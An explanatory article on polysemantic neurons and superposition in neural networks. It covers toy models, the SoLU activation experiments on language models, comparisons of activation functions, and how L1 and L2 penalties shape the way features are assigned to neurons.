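# Polysemantic neurons: preventing them in training or decomposing the trained network

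## Why one neuron responds to several unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. Researchers have found such neurons in practically every image or language model they have examined closely. These neurons are a serious obstacle to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks into something like readable computer programs. Developers can change the training so that fewer polysemantic neurons form, or they can train the network as usual and then split its internal activity into cleaner parts. How promising each approach looks depends on why neurons become polysemantic.

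### Neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then applies a nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each result separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is one unit of a layer to which the activation function applies. The values of all the neurons in a layer on a given input form the layer's activation vector, with one coordinate per neuron. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the neurons are in the MLP layers.

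A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) loosely defined features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. They had considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include a mixture such as "cat plus car" as well as "cat". Counting only properties that humans understand seemed too narrow, because a network might represent something real that people have not yet understood.

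Some neurons, called monosemantic, closely match a single feature. Cammarata and colleagues studied a handful of curve detectors in a vision model over two papers, and the interpretation that these neurons detect curves held up across seven lines of evidence. Many other neurons don't match one feature so closely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They cannot rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they find it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together.

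It is difficult to say exactly how common polysemantic neurons are. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post, reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model (5,203 of roughly 307,000). The rest are not necessarily all polysemantic, since a neuron can also lack a short explanation because its activity has no recognisable pattern. A recognisable pattern is not very strong evidence of what a neuron represents either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the inputs that most excite a random mixture of neurons look coherent about as often as those that most excite a single real neuron.

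### Why a layer has preferred axes

There is no immediate reason why a single neuron should mean anything. An activation vector is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a feature could correspond to any direction in that space. If only linear operations surround a layer, no direction is special. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix, and the next set of weights by its inverse, can change every coordinate without changing the network's outputs. This is true of word embeddings and of a transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which all its layers add their results.

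An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes what the layer computes, so the axes on which the activation function operates are not interchangeable with other axes. These axes are the neurons, and they form what is called a privileged basis. An advantage of aligning a feature with a neuron is that the activation function can set the feature to zero without affecting the others.

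This is only an incentive, so features may still not align with the neuron axes. In their paper on softmax linear units, Elhage and colleagues suggest that this could happen by chance or because there are more features than neurons. The second explanation is the superposition hypothesis.

### Superposition

A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* supplies the standard model. Take d features with values f₁ to f_d, and a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than d. The activation vector is

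h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where the column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. To read feature i back, one projects h onto wᵢ. If all directions have length one, the result is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The sum on the right is interference, the error from other features with overlapping directions. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but m dimensions allow only m such directions. Interference can still be small, because a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are *almost* at right angles. Features also tend to be sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero on any one input, and a feature at zero causes no interference.

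Elhage and colleagues tested whether training really finds such arrangements. They generated artificial data in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained small networks to compress the features into h and rebuild them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset called the bias. For a version without the ReLU, the training loss behaves like

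Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum is the price of overlap. In a linear network the price is never worth paying, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU changes the calculation. When feature i alone is active, at full strength, the price of its overlap with feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlap is now free, and a slightly negative bias makes small positive overlap free as well.

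The trained networks behaved accordingly. Given five features, two dimensions and dense data, they stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, they stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five as a pentagon.

Strictly speaking, this model has no neurons, because h has no activation function. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were active less than about 8% of the time, every neuron was polysemantic, and between those levels the model had both kinds. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so they show which solutions achieve low loss, not necessarily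 what a single run will produce.

### The smallest case

Shi and colleagues work out by hand the case of two features in one dimension, which is enough to show the mechanism. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features point in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reconstructs f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
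|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1−p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1−p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1−p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder is right unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and it misses both. The expected squared error for each feature is p². Each feature's variance is p(1−p), so the share of variance that the decoder explains is R² = 1 − p/(1−p). This is 0.89 when each feature is active a tenth of the time and 0.99 when each is active a hundredth of the time, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

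A linear decoder does much worse. The covariance of f₁ with h equals the variance of f₁, and the variance of h is twice that, so the squared correlation is exactly 1/2 for any p. A linear decoder's output still varies with h when h is negative, so its estimate of f₁ drops every time f₂ is active, which is just as often as f₁ is. Researchers often test for a property by fitting a linear readout, or probe, to the activations, and such a probe can score poorly on a feature that the layer stores.

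Sharing the dimension also gives a lower expected error than giving it to f₁ alone and always guessing 0 for f₂, provided p is below 1/2. The two shared features have a combined expected error of 2p², against p for the dedicated scheme. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that guessing f₂'s average value would be better than guessing 0. That reduces the dedicated scheme's error to p(1−p), so sharing with the plain ReLU decoder has the lower error only when p is below 1/3. Many features of language are far rarer than that. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention that language models have information about people with a modest public presence, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that such models read).

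### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic when a layer has no more features than neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, each feature on its own axis. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, the neurons receive (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each neuron depends on both features and is polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers both values exactly. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features, without reference to neurons.

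*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways a real network could become polysemantic without superposition. Training may stop at a low-loss solution that happens to mix unrelated features. Sparsity makes this more likely, because inputs containing both features are rare and so put little pressure on the network to separate them. Strongly correlated features may share a neuron because the network needs only a weighted combination of them. Mixing can also be part of the computation. For example, a small network can learn to multiply two numbers x and y by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and taking the difference. Its neurons would look polysemantic to anyone who tested them by varying x and y one at a time, even though the network has four neurons for a two-dimensional problem. The post doesn't demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in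 a real model, and its author believes that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

### When a feature gets a neuron of its own

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put a number on the room that each feature takes up. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

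where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It equals 1 when the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as others overlap with it. The capacities in a layer add up to no more than the number of dimensions. In the two-feature example above, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and in the pentagon each has 2/5.

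Since total capacity is limited, giving more to one feature leaves less for the others. Scherlis and colleagues show that when the loss is at its minimum, extra capacity reduces it at the same rate for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would keep reducing the loss faster than this common rate until the dimension is complete, and it gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss more slowly.

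Whether any features share dimensions depends on the data. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly, where the activation function squares its input, features share only if their kurtosis k is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a normal distribution and high for sparse features. When k is above 3, a feature shares if its importance is below the cutoff for getting a full dimension but above 2/(k − 1) times that cutoff. If k is 21, the lower limit is a tenth of the cutoff. When k is 3 or below, the most important features get one dimension each and the network doesn't represent the rest.

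A feature can have a full dimension to itself without having its own neuron. Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change any feature's capacity, so the two rotated features in the earlier example each have a capacity of 1 even though both neurons are polysemantic. To have its own neuron, a feature must matter enough to the loss to get a full dimension, and its direction must also align with the neuron's axis.

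### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Polysemantic neurons can come from a shortage of dimensions or from accidents of training, and the cause determines what is lost by getting rid of them.

If a layer has fewer dimensions than there are useful features, sharing neurons helps the network perform its task. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models quite easily by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations (a term in the loss that sums their absolute values). This raised the loss, because the penalty in effect deletes the less important features. No training method can avoid this trade-off at a fixed width, but widening the layer can. They expect that a monosemantic network would have to be significantly larger to match one with superposition. However, they point out that the amount of computation matters more than the number of neurons, and that a network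 that computed only its active neurons might lose little by giving each feature its own neuron.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident during training, even when the layer has room for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues, whose 2024 work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. They found that random initial weights can cause several features to share a neuron, and regularization then keeps them there. This is called incidental polysemanticity. A network of the same size with one feature per neuron would perform equally well, so a better choice of initialization or penalty could in principle remove this polysemanticity without reducing performance.

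Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model. A list of what each neuron responds to cannot settle the question, because both causes produce the same kind of list. The answer would be useful because a technique that works on one cause may do nothing for the other. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of disentangled representation learning, a large field whose methods almost always assume fewer underlying variables than the model has dimensions. These methods suit features that merely do not line up with individual neurons, but would fail where superposition is substantial.

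In *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022), Elhage and colleagues described two options, creating models with less superposition or dealing with superposition after training. They chose the first and designed an activation function, SoLU, to encourage features to align with neurons. Their intuition was that avoiding superposition during training, if possible at all, would be easier than dealing with it later. Three months later, *Toy Models of Superposition*, by many of the same people, gave some reasons for this view. Interference already pushes features apart during training, but the overlap is fixed afterwards. Anyone decomposing a finished network must also guess how many features to look for, and for a large language model Elhage and colleagues imagined factoring a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens. However, decomposition doesn't risk making the model worse at its task,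 which is a large part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers now mostly use for it. Elhage and colleagues also considered a hybrid possible, in which training reduces superposition without eliminating it, making the network easier to decompose.

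## Changing the activation function

The activation function sets the neuron axes apart from other directions, so changing it could make features more likely to align with those axes. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tested the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, in language models of up to about 50 billion parameters. Many more neurons looked interpretable on a quick inspection, but there were signs that other features had become harder to find.

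### How neurons can compete

The original transformer used ReLU, or max(0, x). Early language models such as BERT and GPT-3 switched to the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU (*Ghost in the Kernel*, 2026). GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so the output is close to x for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Unlike ReLU, GELU is smooth at zero and dips below zero for negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.17.

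GELU(x) is nearly the same as x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. In effect, each neuron multiplies its input by a gate, and the gate depends only on that neuron's own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x), which makes the gates in a layer add up to 1. For neuron i this gives

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

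A neuron can now have a large gate only if the other neurons' gates are small. The large values in (4, 1, 4, 1) suppress the small ones, so the vector becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays about the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

The last two inputs differ in length as well as direction, so part of the contrast comes from length. A fairer comparison is between (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2), which both have length 4.

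| Function | Output for (4, 0, 0, 0) | Output for (2, 2, 2, 2) | Lengths of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 and 4 |
| GELU | (4.0, 0, 0, 0) | (1.95, 1.95, 1.95, 1.95) | 4.0 and 3.9 |
| SoLU | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3.8 and 1 |

ReLU and GELU treat the two inputs almost the same. SoLU passes on almost all of the concentrated one and only a quarter of the spread-out one, so a feature has much more effect on later layers if it sits on a single neuron. SoLU is also superlinear, so doubling an input more than doubles the output. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) gives about 1.4 on the first neuron, while (4, 0, 0, 0) gives 3.8.

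Competition between neurons is stronger in a layer with thousands of them. If 4,095 other neurons have inputs of zero, each still adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, so a neuron needs an input above ln 4,095, or about 8.3, for its gate to exceed one half.

### The experiment on language models

Elhage and colleagues trained transformers in pairs, one with SoLU and one without, and compared the neurons of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The 64-layer models had about 50 billion parameters. The team picked 60 neurons at random from each model, 600 in all. For each neuron, a team member read about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted. After one to two minutes, the evaluator marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The evaluators did not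 know which model a neuron came from.

In the models with up to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of the baseline neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons on each side, the 64-layer gap is about five neurons, or roughly one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With the smaller models pooled, there are 240 neurons on each side, and the gap is more than five standard errors.

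Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank in the largest model. Neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a reader may not recognise in two minutes, or SoLU may have less effect in very deep networks. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use SoLU on the most important models, which are even larger.

The evaluators also differed in their standards. Two marked about 40% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, while the third marked about 20% and 60%. The third was apparently less willing to overlook weak activations. This could mean that SoLU helps more under a stricter definition of "interpretable", but Elhage and colleagues hesitate to conclude much from one person's ratings.

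Unlike the baseline models, the SoLU models also had an extra LayerNorm, a step that normalises the activations, directly after the activation function. To measure its effect, the team trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU and rated 60 of its neurons. The share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the shares in the baseline and SoLU models. SoLU itself may therefore account for only about half of the improvement, although 60 neurons from one model give a rough estimate at best.

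Some of the neuron interpretations hold up under closer examination. In a one-layer transformer, a neuron's effect on the output is essentially linear, so its weights show which tokens it makes more likely. The researchers found a neuron that responded to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Its weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, as one would expect if the interpretation is right. In the larger models, three neurons in early layers responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. Before SoLU, the same researchers had made almost no progress with the first MLP layer of any model, despite considerable effort.

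### The price of SoLU and the effect of LayerNorm

Without the extra LayerNorm, models with SoLU performed like ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a drop. However, *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) suggests that limiting interference can improve accuracy in image networks with fewer than 1.5 million parameters.

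Adding the LayerNorm removed the penalty. At every size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the SoLU model performed like a baseline model with 0.95 to 1.05 times as many parameters, and training slowed by less than 1%. SoLU seemed somewhat better on arithmetic and somewhat worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with no consistent difference across the other tests. The team had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so these results may understate its performance.

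LayerNorm can undo SoLU's penalty on spread-out features. SoLU penalises these features by shrinking the whole vector, but LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so shrinking the whole vector doesn't change the result. Suppose a feature is spread over two of four neurons and gives the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks this to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but LayerNorm then turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature on a single neuron, with the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) after both steps. Both outputs have a length of 2, so the spread-out feature ends up no smaller than the single-neuron one.

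The spread-out feature does have much less effect when a neuron-aligned feature is also active. If another feature drives the fourth neuron to 4, the inputs become (1, 1, 0, 4). After SoLU and LayerNorm, the first two outputs exceed the third by only 0.03, compared with 2 when the spread-out feature was active alone. Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models contain two tiers of features, with neuron-aligned features dominating whenever they are present and the rest having a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

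LayerNorm also changes what the softmax contributes. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A network that applied x · exp(x) to each neuron separately, followed by LayerNorm, would behave identically. So in the models that performed well, the pressure to represent each feature with a single neuron comes from the steep exponential and the normalisation. LayerNorm creates some competition between neurons because one very large activation raises the standard deviation by which it divides all the others. This may be why LayerNorm alone produced part of the improvement. The softmax denominator affects only the activations before LayerNorm, which are the ones the team examined.

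The recovery in performance is also some evidence that superposition explains why neurons are polysemantic, because it came when the network could again use features spread over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for preferring the superposition hypothesis to its alternatives. The evidence is not very strong, because they had originally added the LayerNorm to control the scale of the activations and make training easier, which may also have helped performance.

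### What the strongest activations leave out

If spread-out features survive in small activations, they should be visible in the weak responses of neurons that otherwise seem to respond to only one feature. Elhage and colleagues looked for them in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description, using activations from before and after the LayerNorm. Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal test of a single neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew which activations they came from, but the team thought the effect too striking to dismiss.

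The experiment with 660 neurons could not have detected this, because the evaluators saw only strong activations, taken from before the LayerNorm. They also usually did not see cases where the supposed pattern occurred but the neuron failed to respond, so a neuron that responded to only part of a category could have seemed to represent all of it.

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to this effect. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least for networks designed to have clean strong activations. They now think the measure is probably a poor guide for architectural experiments that aim at monosemantic models. SoLU is especially prone to this problem because it works by widening the gap between strong and weak activations. The rise from 35% to 60% is good evidence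 that strong activations became more coherent, but much weaker evidence that the neurons became monosemantic.

"Monosemantic" has no single definition in practice. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use, including whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether it reliably detects a particular concept, and whether it plays a single causal role in the computation. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The SoLU evaluators tested something close to the first criterion, and only for strong activations.

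In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic report that neurons remained polysemantic even in models that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the strongest possible form of competition between neurons. They do not believe that architectural changes alone can produce a fully monosemantic language model, at least with the loss function that language models normally use. A different activation function may still make a network somewhat easier to read, or easier to decompose afterwards.

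### Whether smoothness helps

Elhage and colleagues designed SoLU to be superlinear and approximately sparse, with large activations suppressing small ones. They don't claim that smoothness explains why SoLU neurons looked more interpretable than the baseline neurons, and it cannot, because GELU, the function SoLU replaced, is also smooth.

Results from automated scoring are also consistent with an effect of sparsity. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write short explanations of neurons and to score them. OpenAI reported that the scores improved when the team switched the model under study to a sparse activation function.

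In theory, a smoother activation function could make neurons either more or less polysemantic. For inputs near zero, GELU(x) is roughly x/2, and halving every input treats all directions alike. A layer with weak GELU activations is therefore almost linear and puts little pressure on features to align with neurons. ReLU has its kink at zero, so it distinguishes the neuron axes however weak the activations are. But ReLU also makes superposition less disruptive, because it sets negative interference to zero. GELU lets some of it through, turning an interference of −1 into −0.16.

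The toy comparisons are partly consistent with this second effect. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* repeats the compression experiment with ReLU, GELU, SiLU (x · sigmoid(x), a close relative of GELU), the sigmoid, tanh and SoLU. In one version, the network has one dimension for two features. When the features were absent more than 90% of the time, ReLU networks stored both at almost every level of relative importance, while GELU and SiLU networks often stored only one. In another version, with ten features and five dimensions, GELU and SiLU networks generally put at most two features in a dimension, and one of the two dominated.

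Other smooth functions gave quite different results. Networks with tanh had almost no superposition, while networks with the sigmoid had it in every dimension as soon as the features were at all sparse. The two functions differ only by stretching and shifting (tanh(x) = 2 · sigmoid(2x) − 1). The results likely differed because the features took values between 0 and 1, which is the sigmoid's range, whereas half of tanh's range is negative and useless for the task. The useful half behaves much like a linear function, and linear networks do not use superposition. So the fit between a function's range and the data mattered more than whether the function had a kink.

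SoLU gave very polysemantic results in this comparison, which seems to contradict the findings in language models. But the comparison shows how much overlap different output functions tolerate, not whether a function on a hidden layer pushes features onto single neurons. These toy networks apply the activation function to the rebuilt features at the output, and the compressed layer, as in the original toy model, has no neurons for features to align with. At the output, SoLU makes the rebuilt features compete, although they are independent and several may be present at once.

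An informal extension of the same set-up to 26 activation functions besides ReLU reached the opposite conclusion about smoothness, that smooth, non-negative and asymmetric functions favour superposition. Not all of its results fit this, since GELU showed less superposition than ReLU as the features became sparser. Perhaps more interestingly, the loss varied little between functions, even where the amount of superposition varied a lot.

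### A test with neurons in the right place

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) compared activation functions on a hidden layer in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*. They trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to predict a number from artificial data. The data came in clusters, and the answer in each cluster depended on a different direction, or set of directions, in the input. The task therefore required identifying an input's cluster and applying the rule for that cluster.

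They call a neuron specialized if its weights point almost entirely into the space spanned by one cluster's centre and its predictive directions (a cosine of at least 0.9). They then measure how exclusively a specialized neuron responds to its cluster. If h is the neuron's activation and c its cluster, the monosemanticity score is

M = E[h² | c] / Σᵣ E[h² | r]

where the sum runs over all clusters. M is 1 if the neuron responds to a single cluster. If it responds equally to all of them, M is 1/25 in the first experiment, which had 25 clusters, and 1/50 in the other two.

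| Experiment | Function | Active neurons | Specialized, % of active | Mean M of specialized neurons | Specialized with M above 1/2, % of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clusters, directions at right angles | ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 0.65 | 10 |
| | GELU | 431 | 78 | 0.44 | 36 |
| 50 clusters, overlapping directions | ReLU | 3,332 | 22 | 0.97 | 22 |
| | GELU | 502 | 75 | 0.66 | 49 |
| 50 clusters, three directions each | ReLU | 3,378 | 24 | 0.98 | 24 |
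| | GELU | 1,068 | 71 | 0.72 | 56 |

The last column multiplies the share of active neurons that are specialized by the share of specialized neurons that respond mainly to their own cluster. It reverses the ranking in the previous column. In every experiment, specialized neurons respond more exclusively to their own cluster in ReLU networks than in GELU networks. But GELU networks rely on far fewer neurons, and most of these are specialized, so a randomly chosen active neuron is more likely to be both specialized and fairly exclusive in a GELU network. The comparison is incomplete because Abedsoltan and colleagues report M only for specialized neurons, and other neurons may also respond mainly to one cluster.

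Part of GELU's lower score may come from its small negative outputs. A ReLU neuron can be exactly zero on every cluster except its own, while a GELU neuron usually has a small activation on each of the other 24 or 49 clusters, and these add up in the denominator of M. They make the neuron harder to understand only if they affect the output, which M doesn't measure.

The advantage of the kink was clearer for gated functions. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, g and v, and multiplies v by an activation function of g. ReGLU uses ReLU(g) · v, and SwiGLU, which *Ghost in the Kernel* describes as widely used in modern language models, replaces ReLU with the smooth SiLU. In the three experiments, specialized ReGLU neurons had mean scores of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00, against 0.67, 0.66 and 0.59 for SwiGLU. The share of active neurons that were both specialized and fairly exclusive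 was about the same in the first experiment (42% for ReGLU and 41% for SwiGLU), but ReGLU's share was much higher in the other two (75% against 27%, and 95% against 36%).

These are small networks trained on squared error, with clusters standing in for features. Abedsoltan and colleagues also chose training settings by validation error, so the settings may have differed between activation functions. Still, the results give little support to the idea that smoothness by itself makes neurons monosemantic. A separate toy experiment cannot isolate the effect of smoothness either, because it introduced GELU and an L2 penalty together.

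### Chess models and gated language models

Chess is a more realistic test with known features, because the position on the board provides a list of properties that a model ought to track. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer transformers on written records of chess games and examined the MLP neurons in the sixth layer. Their coverage score is the average, across board properties, of how well the best neuron for each property detects it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their reconstruction score measures how well the board can be recovered from the activations.

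| Function | Validation loss (lower is better) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| GEGLU (gated, with GELU) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |

SoLU did worse than GELU on both interpretability scores. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support. The result does not flatly contradict the 2022 ratings, because the human evaluators judged whether each neuron had a recognisable pattern, while coverage measures whether each known property has a good neuron. SoLU could make more neurons readable and still leave more properties without a good neuron, which would be expected if some features survive only in small activations. The chess result is more worrying for someone who wants to know everything a layer represents.

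The evidence on ReLU is mixed even within this work, and the effect of its kink evidently depends on the rest of the architecture. In the table, ReLU is slightly worse than GELU. In a separate comparison across models of different sizes, Yang and colleagues found that making activations sparser, by using ReLU or keeping only the largest activations, typically improved coverage. They also tried both functions in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several small MLPs and uses only some of them for each token. Switching from GELU to ReLU in this model raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 and left coverage almost unchanged (0.424 and 0.418). The average number of nonzero activations fell from about 4,091 to about 166. The GELU figure is so high because GELU outputs, however small, are almost never exactly zero.

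GEGLU's low scores matter because most current language models use gated functions of this kind. Gating also makes it harder to tell what a neuron responds to. *GLUScope* (2026) presents a tool for inspecting such neurons and points out that g and v can each be positive or negative. The four possible sign combinations have quite different functions in some neurons. A strong positive output can come from two positive values or, with a smooth gate, from a slightly negative g and a very negative v. Looking at strong positive activations, as the SoLU evaluators did, would mix these cases together.

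The choice between GELU and SiLU, two smooth gate functions, seems to make little difference. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares them in the gated layers of small transformers. Individual neurons concentrated only weakly on a single Fourier component, scoring 0.17 with both functions, while the leading direction in the layer scored 0.49 with GELU and 0.48 with SiLU. With either function, the layer had clean directions that did not line up with its neurons. The patterns of specialization that did arise depended on the random initial weights.

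## What L1 and L2 penalties do to the assignment of features to neurons

Adding an L1 penalty to the loss can also push features towards single neurons, but an L2 penalty has no such effect. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and the layer has two neurons. The direction is (1, 0) if the feature uses only the first neuron and about (0.71, 0.71) if it uses both equally. The L2 penalty, which sums squares, is 1 in both cases. The L1 penalty, which sums absolute values, is 1 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second. If the feature uses 100 neurons equally, the L1 penalty is 10, while the L2 penalty is still 1.

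An L1 penalty favours features that align with neurons. An L2 penalty depends only on a vector's length, so it has no preferred axes. Suppose a feature starts at (0.8, 0.6) across two neurons. An L2 step that removes a tenth of each entry gives (0.72, 0.54), which points in the same direction. An L1 step that subtracts 0.1 from each entry gives (0.7, 0.5), which points slightly closer to the first axis. After enough L1 steps, the smaller entry reaches zero while the larger one is still positive.

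However, neither L1 nor L2 penalizes a neuron for serving several features. If two features never occur together and the output layer has a ReLU, all three arrangements below reconstruct both features perfectly.

| Arrangement | Feature directions | Polysemantic neurons | L2 cost | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both features on both neurons | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
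| One neuron, opposite signs | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L2 penalty is the same for all three arrangements. The L1 penalty rules out the second but is the same for the first and third, so which of those two a network learns depends on its initial weights.

### How the largest weight wins

The shared arrangement is a case of incidental polysemanticity, the subject of *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024). An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, derives how an L1 penalty can lead to it. The derivation uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with n features and at least as many neurons. Each input contains exactly one feature, with a value of 1. The hidden activations are h = Wx and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh), with no biases and no activation function on the hidden layer.

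The L1 penalty applies to the activations. But when only feature i is present, h is simply wᵢ, the direction of that feature, so in this model the penalty has the same effect as an L1 penalty on the weights. This would not hold if several features could be active at once. The loss is

Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ|wᵢ|₁ ]

where |wᵢ|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Up to constant factors, gradient descent changes wᵢ at the rate

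(1 − |wᵢ|²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

The first term lengthens wᵢ until it reaches length 1. The middle term pushes wᵢ away from any feature that it overlaps positively. The L1 term pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed.

At the start, the weights are small random numbers and each feature uses all the neurons a little. Interference is weak, so we can ignore it. The size of feature i's weight on neuron k changes at the rate (1 − |wᵢ|²)|wᵢₖ| − λ. The growth term is proportional to the weight's size, but the L1 pull, λ, is the same for all weights. A weight grows if its size is above λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) and shrinks if it is below. The gap between any two of the feature's nonzero weights keeps widening, so the weight that starts out largest is the last one left.

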